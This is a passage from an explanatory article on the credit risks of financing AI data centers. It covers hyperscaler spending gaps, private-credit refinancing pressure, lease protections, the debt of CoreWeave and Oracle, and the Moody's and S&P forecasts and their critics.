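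The commitments still matter to lenders because they limit how far a company can cut back. A company that wants to spend less in 2027 can drop projects it has not started, but it must take delivery of what it has ordered or negotiate a way out. In August, KBRA studied the same five companies, plus Nvidia and Broadcom, and concluded that such commitments were changing their credit profiles. The commitments it listed included agreements to buy computing from other cloud companies, so some hyperscalers depend on weaker companies to finish data centers.

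### Private credit and the loans due from 2027 to 2029

Funds and insurers lend much of this money through private credit. On 27 October Moody's named three risks in that market: growing exposure to AI, business ties among the companies involved, and a large volume of loans (across all industries) due from 2027 to 2029.

Many of those loans are unrelated to AI. Private lenders made them to mid-sized companies between 2020 and 2022, and interest rates in many regions are now far above their 2021 level, according to 财新网's *穆迪：私募信贷对接AI融资，哪些风险点值得关注* (2026). Suppose a company borrowed $100 million at 6% in 2021 and earns $12 million a year before interest. If it refinances at 10%, its annual interest rises from $6 million to $10 million, and a modest drop in earnings would leave it unable to cover the interest.

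Moody's looked at 607 such companies without public ratings. Collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which buy company loans with investors' money, hold their loans. Moody's expected 5.8% of the companies, or about 35, to default in the 12 months to June 2026. The same funds often lend to AI borrowers too, though the rate doesn't measure how those borrowers will do. At that rate, a fund with $10 billion in loans like these would lose $290 million in a year if it recovered half of what the defaulting companies owed. It may then have less money for data centers, or charge more for its loans.

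Some data-center debt comes due in the same years. A typical CMBS loan from 2025 first matures in 2027 and cannot be extended past 2030. Five-year ABS notes from 2024 come up for repayment in 2029. Borrowers also have to replace construction loans once the building opens. All of these borrowers will compete for new financing with the companies that borrowed in 2021.

The owner of the hypothetical $1 billion building can still make its loan payments after a fairly large rise in interest rates if the building has a tenant. Repaying $700 million over 15 years takes $72 million a year at 6% and $87 million at 9%. The payments would equal the full $100 million of annual rent at about 11.5%. Refinancing is much harder if the building is delayed and earns no rent. Moody's advised lenders to check whether a data center is operating and producing cash, since even a completed one may lack electricity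 or paying users.

Private lenders seem likely to take on more of this risk. Michael Arougheti, chief executive of the investment firm Ares, estimated on 29 October that AI would need more than $5 trillion through 2030, including about $2 trillion for buildings and their power supply. He described a shift from equity and investment-grade borrowing toward private credit and leveraged loans, which are loans to companies already heavily in debt. Another investment firm, Carlyle, expects private credit to provide roughly $1 trillion. Carlyle compared the danger to the lenders' earlier concentration in software companies and urged them to set limits "before the buildout accelerates further, not after," according to Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026), which quotes a Reuters report.

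### The lenders' reply

The large investment firms respond that their tenants are strong and their leases are long. EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026) collects what three of them told Reuters or their investors in October.

| Firm | Length of leases | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Owl | Generally 15 to 20 years | Rent rises every year |
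| Ares | 12 to 15 years | Tenants are investment-grade hyperscalers, rent follows inflation, tenants cannot terminate |
| Blackstone | First period of 15 to 20 years for most of its data centers | 96% of counterparties are investment grade |

These leases protect well against renewal risk, provided that the rent repays the loan before the leases end. Ares's ban on termination also removes the risk that a tenant will cancel because a building is late.

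Blue Owl's description fits its best-known project, Hyperion, less well. Meta's first lease there lasts only four years, and the lenders rely on Meta's guarantee. Blue Owl had more than 130 data centers open or under construction, with close to 14 gigawatts of capacity, so Hyperion, though large, is not necessarily typical. Blue Owl had another 21 gigawatts of projects in its pipeline, and a lender to those would need to see the actual leases.

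A long lease also does not reduce counterparty risk. Blackstone's executives said its counterparties had an average market value of $2.5 trillion. Few companies are worth that much, so a small group of technology giants must dominate the list. The label "investment grade" also covers tenants as different as Microsoft and Oracle.

Anubhav Arora of Fitch made a different objection in July, according to Longport. He said investors look at whether Google or Meta stands behind a lease and overlook that rent begins only when the project is complete. Fitch had given its highest score in the sector to a deal with Oracle, the weakest of the five giants, because Oracle had agreed to pay rent from a fixed date whether or not the building was finished. Credit analysts at Goldman Sachs also found that investors tended to treat bonds from different joint ventures as if they were the same.

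### Spending more than the companies earn

The November report added that Moody's expects the six companies to invest $800 billion in 2026, but that their businesses produced only $644 billion in cash after dividends in the 12 months to June. The companies can cover the $156 billion gap only by borrowing, selling shares or using up savings.

The companies would need 24% more cash than they produced in the year to June to pay for $800 billion of spending in 2026 without outside money, and 55% more to pay for $1 trillion in 2027. The gap for 2026 may be smaller, because the cash figure covers a different period from the spending figure.

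However, the combined gap understates how much the companies will borrow. If one company has $50 billion left over and another is $50 billion short, their combined gap is zero, but the second still has to find $50 billion. Reuters reported in November, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. That is about twice the gap, though some of the money will replace older debt.

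Moody's thinks most of the hyperscalers can afford to borrow more, but it expects more of the risk to move to the banks, private credit funds and other investors that finance data centers. Both can be true because a technology company can obtain the same capacity in several ways, and each gives lenders a different claim. The table assumes that the company wants the hypothetical $1 billion building but no longer needs it after four years.

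| How the company obtains the capacity | What it has promised | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the data center and sells $700 million of its own bonds | To repay the bonds, whatever happens to the building | The company |
| Leases the building for 15 years | $1.5 billion of rent | The company |
| Leases it for four years without a guarantee | $400 million of rent | The developer first, then the lender, which is still owed $568 million |
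| Buys four years of computing from a smaller cloud company that leases the building for 15 | Four years of payments | The smaller company, then its lenders if it fails |

In the first two cases, lenders lose money only if a very strong company fails. In the other two, they can lose money even if that company remains financially healthy, because it can leave. A hyperscaler can therefore get flexibility if lenders to its landlords and suppliers accept the risk in return for higher interest. The guarantees that Moody's counted in September return some of that risk to the hyperscalers.

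Moody's analysts warned that if cash flow keeps falling behind investment, the companies' debt will grow relative to their earnings. Higher financing costs might eventually slow their spending, particularly for those with less room to borrow. A loss of confidence in AI could raise those costs further. 观点网's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026) reports that Moody's saw the greatest pressure on small and medium-sized cloud companies and AI developers that depend on outside funding.

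Moody's issued this warning even though it expects customers to want as much AI computing as ever in 2027. It also expects shortages of chips and power to make US data centers slower and more expensive to build. In the short term, then, a borrower is more likely to get into trouble because of late construction or expensive financing than because of weak demand. Over a longer period, customers will keep paying only if AI makes their own businesses more profitable, and Moody's does not expect AI to noticeably raise productivity across the economy in 2027.

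### Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each have debt of less than one year's EBITDA, according to Euronext. Microsoft is the only one that Moody's rates Aaa, which makes it the safest tenant for lenders.

Oracle's reported debt of $129.5 billion was about 4.3 times its EBITDA, excluding leases that had not begun. Moody's wrote in February that no other hyperscaler building AI infrastructure had started with as much debt or as large a cash deficit. Oracle can still borrow, but financing the same data center costs it much more than it would cost Microsoft. After S&P's July downgrade, FactSet (2026) warned that a similar downgrade by Moody's would probably push Oracle's bond prices down further, but Moody's kept Oracle's rating at Baa2 in November.

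CoreWeave, which Moody's rated Ba3 in July, has the least room for error. In October its bonds fell to distressed levels, prices at which investors see a serious chance of default, and some yielded 15% to 16%. The annual cost of insuring its debt rose to about 1,200 basis points (12%), or $1.2 million for $10 million of bonds. If lenders could expect to recover 40% after a default, that price would be fair for a company with a 20% chance of defaulting each year. The true chance is probably lower, because the price also includes the sellers' profit and compensation for taking the risk.

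CoreWeave's debt is large for its income, too. When Moody's first rated the company in 2025, it expected debt to fall below four times EBITDA by the end of 2026 and said it could downgrade the company if the ratio stayed above 4.5, according to *CoreWeave gets Ba3 CFR from Moody's, $1.5bn senior unsecured notes rated B1*. By October 2026 CoreWeave had about $50 billion of debt, so it would need EBITDA of $12.5 billion a year to bring the ratio down to four. Third-quarter revenue was $3.66 billion, or $14.6 billion at an annual rate, so EBITDA would have to be about 85% of revenue. This is very unlikely for a company that pays for buildings, power and staff. Moody's may adjust the figures and allow for projects that have debt but no revenue yet, but CoreWeave still does not look able to reach the ratio Moody's expected.

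Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, reported that CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue was 168% higher than a year earlier and that it had raised its forecast, although one analyst called the company "a structurally challenged business". CoreWeave's managers said on 10 November that they did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at such yields. They plan to rely mainly on customer prepayments and on loans for individual contracts, which can cover 70% to 100% of a project's cost, along with supplier credit and CoreWeave's own cash flow. CoreWeave expected to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months.

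This plan could work as long as customers want the capacity badly enough to pay for it early. It does less for holders of CoreWeave's existing unsecured bonds. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, examined seven of the company's loan agreements and found that the cash from each contract first repays the loan for that contract. Bondholders depend on what is left. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that, if the third-quarter pace continues, 43% to 62% of the principal due in 2027 will lie outside those loans. Customers who prepay will also bring in less cash later.

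CoreWeave's borrowing costs differ so much because some of its lenders are paid before others. In March, lenders to its Meta project accepted about 5.9% on the fixed-rate part of their loan, less than half of what the parent company's bonds yielded in October. Market conditions worsened between those dates, but the March lenders also have first claim on Meta's payments.

### S&P's higher forecasts

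S&P expects even more spending than Moody's does. Both estimates cover six companies, five of which are Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, but S&P includes SpaceX, Elon Musk's space and AI company, instead of CoreWeave.

| S&P forecast | Companies | Capital expenditure | Recovery of free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in 2026 | Five, without SpaceX | About $750 billion in 2026, $1 trillion by 2029 | 2027 or 2028 |
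| 27 August | Six | More than $1.3 trillion by 2027 | Not before 2029 |
| 3 September | Six | More than $7 trillion from 2025 to 2030 | Not before 2029 |
| Early December | Six | More than $1.4 trillion in 2027, more than $8 trillion from 2025 to 2030 | |

The first row comes from The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* and the second from S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026). The September total appears in EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026), and the December forecast in EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026).

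The choice of companies probably explains only part of the difference between S&P's estimate of more than $1.4 trillion for 2027 and Moody's estimate of more than $1 trillion. Both agencies count the same five companies, but S&P adds SpaceX and Moody's adds CoreWeave. If they agreed about the shared five, SpaceX would have to spend roughly $400 billion more than CoreWeave in a single year. It could not easily do that with the $94 billion of cash it had after selling shares in June. S&P must expect more spending from the shared five or count more kinds of spending. Both agencies give only a minimum, so the actual difference could be larger or smaller.

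S&P expects all six companies to spend more cash than they produce in both 2026 and 2027. Moody's reached a similar result for its group as a whole, but S&P's is harsher because it applies to Microsoft and Alphabet individually. S&P's forecasts generally assume that revenue will grow faster in 2028 while spending grows more slowly. It had earlier hoped a recovery would begin in 2027 or 2028. That date moved back within months, which matters to lenders even if the change of companies accounts for some of the delay.

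Overcapacity is one of the risks S&P is watching. FactSet was somewhat reassured that SpaceX and reportedly Meta had begun leasing computing capacity to others, since this showed strong demand from AI developers and brought in money quickly. But customers can leave some of those contracts at short notice, so the income could disappear just when the owner needs it.

Mark Habib, who leads S&P's work on digital infrastructure, said at a meeting in London on 19 October that hyperscalers might carry more AI debt than outsiders can see, because they sometimes back a large development or a smaller AI company without disclosing it, and S&P may not rate the deal. S&P had no estimate of the amount, but if he is right, even the $2.8 trillion figure is incomplete.

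### Do the agencies rate AI debt too generously?

Critics think the agencies have been slow to act on their own warnings. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* compares triple-A ratings on data-center securitizations to the top ratings that agencies gave securities made from bad mortgages before 2008. One securitization it cites, by TechCore, a company of the investment firm GI Partners, relies on a single redeveloped building in Illinois.

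A triple-A rating on a single building normally applies only to the senior notes, which are repaid first and so are better protected from losses. Suppose the owner of the $1 billion building sells $400 million of senior notes and $250 million of junior notes. If the building later sells for $450 million, the junior investors lose $200 million and the senior investors lose nothing. The senior investors lose money only if the price falls below $400 million. But a remote data center without a tenant could be worth less than that, and a triple-A rating implies that such a loss is very unlikely. S&P caps its ratings of data-center ABS at A+, which shows that at least one agency has some doubts about triple-A ratings for this debt.

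GlobalCapital also questioned the ratings of SpaceX, which was losing money when it sold $20 billion of bonds in June. Moody's rated it Baa1, two steps above the lowest investment grade, and S&P and Fitch gave it similar ratings. SpaceX had more cash than the $66 billion it owed, so bondholders were well protected at the time. They will be less protected if the company spends the cash on AI before it makes a profit.

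Anthropic and OpenAI may be a harder test for the rating agencies. The Financial Times reported that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, which advise both companies on selling shares to the public, were lobbying the agencies to rate the companies investment grade after they list. An agency that refuses may lose business to a competitor. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion in July, but GlobalCapital countered that revenue and a high share price do not repay debt, and that computing costs were rising about as fast as sales.

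Bond prices partly support the critics. The October prices of CoreWeave's bonds implied more credit risk than Moody's July rating, which was only three steps below investment grade. But bond prices also reflect investors' fear and how easily they can sell. Habib said S&P saw no major disconnect between its ratings and the fall in AI-related bond prices that required a rating change at that point. He thought the main threat to the hyperscalers' ratings was profits falling short of expectations.

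S&P downgraded Oracle in July and gave Meta a negative outlook in October, which is also evidence that the agencies do act. But they mostly react to borrowing after companies have committed to it, and commitments worth $1.6 trillion appeared in about half a year.

### Falling shares, falling bonds and downgrades

Investors became more cautious in the second half of the year. Orders for new hyperscaler bonds fell from about five times the amount on sale in February to twice the amount by July, according to Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist. The companies could still sell every bond, but buyers with more choice can ask for higher interest.

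AI shares fell sharply in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. The declines were smaller than the 40% fall that Gusdorf's team at Moody's had imagined in January, but investors had the same worries as in that scenario, about how companies would finance AI and what they would earn from it.

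In late November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system. Its Financial Stability Report called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters, and said this made trouble in one area more likely to spread. The Bank still considered share prices "stretched" on some measures after the fall. It shares Habib's concern about opacity, and its view carries extra weight because it earns nothing from rating or arranging the deals.

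A fall in share prices does not directly cost lenders money, but bondholders who have to sell can lose money even without a default. Suppose an investor paid $100 for a five-year CoreWeave bond with 9% interest, and other investors now demand a 15.5% yield. The bond is now worth about $78. An investor who sells now loses about 22%, while one who holds the bond for the full five years receives all the promised interest and principal if CoreWeave makes every payment.

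CoreWeave's problems also affected similar companies. *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* (Burns, 2026) reported on 22 October that the price of CoreWeave's debt had fallen again as a South Korean "neocloud", a specialist in renting out AI computing, did badly in its first share sale. Analysts thought such companies had other ways to raise money. James Martin, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC, said investors were still willing to finance projects further from completion but were "demanding more compensation for it."

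The clearest downgrade came in July, when S&P cut Oracle's long-term rating. PPC Land reported that S&P also cut the rating of Oracle's commercial paper, the debt it sells to borrow for a few weeks or months, from A-2 to A-3. Many buyers of commercial paper accept only the stronger grades, so Oracle may have to rely more on long-term debt. S&P gave the new ratings a stable outlook, meaning it did not expect to change them again soon.

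S&P expects investors to have enough money for AI infrastructure in 2027 and does not foresee a general halt in lending. It thinks weaker borrowers will pay more and may lose access to the market sooner. The extra interest that investors demand on risky debt was still unusually low in early December, so it has room to rise. S&P also named falling prices for AI output as a risk, because a data center's customers may earn less from each unit of computing they rent. Moody's forecast that credit quality would decline unevenly, with higher interest and energy bills hurting the most indebted companies most.
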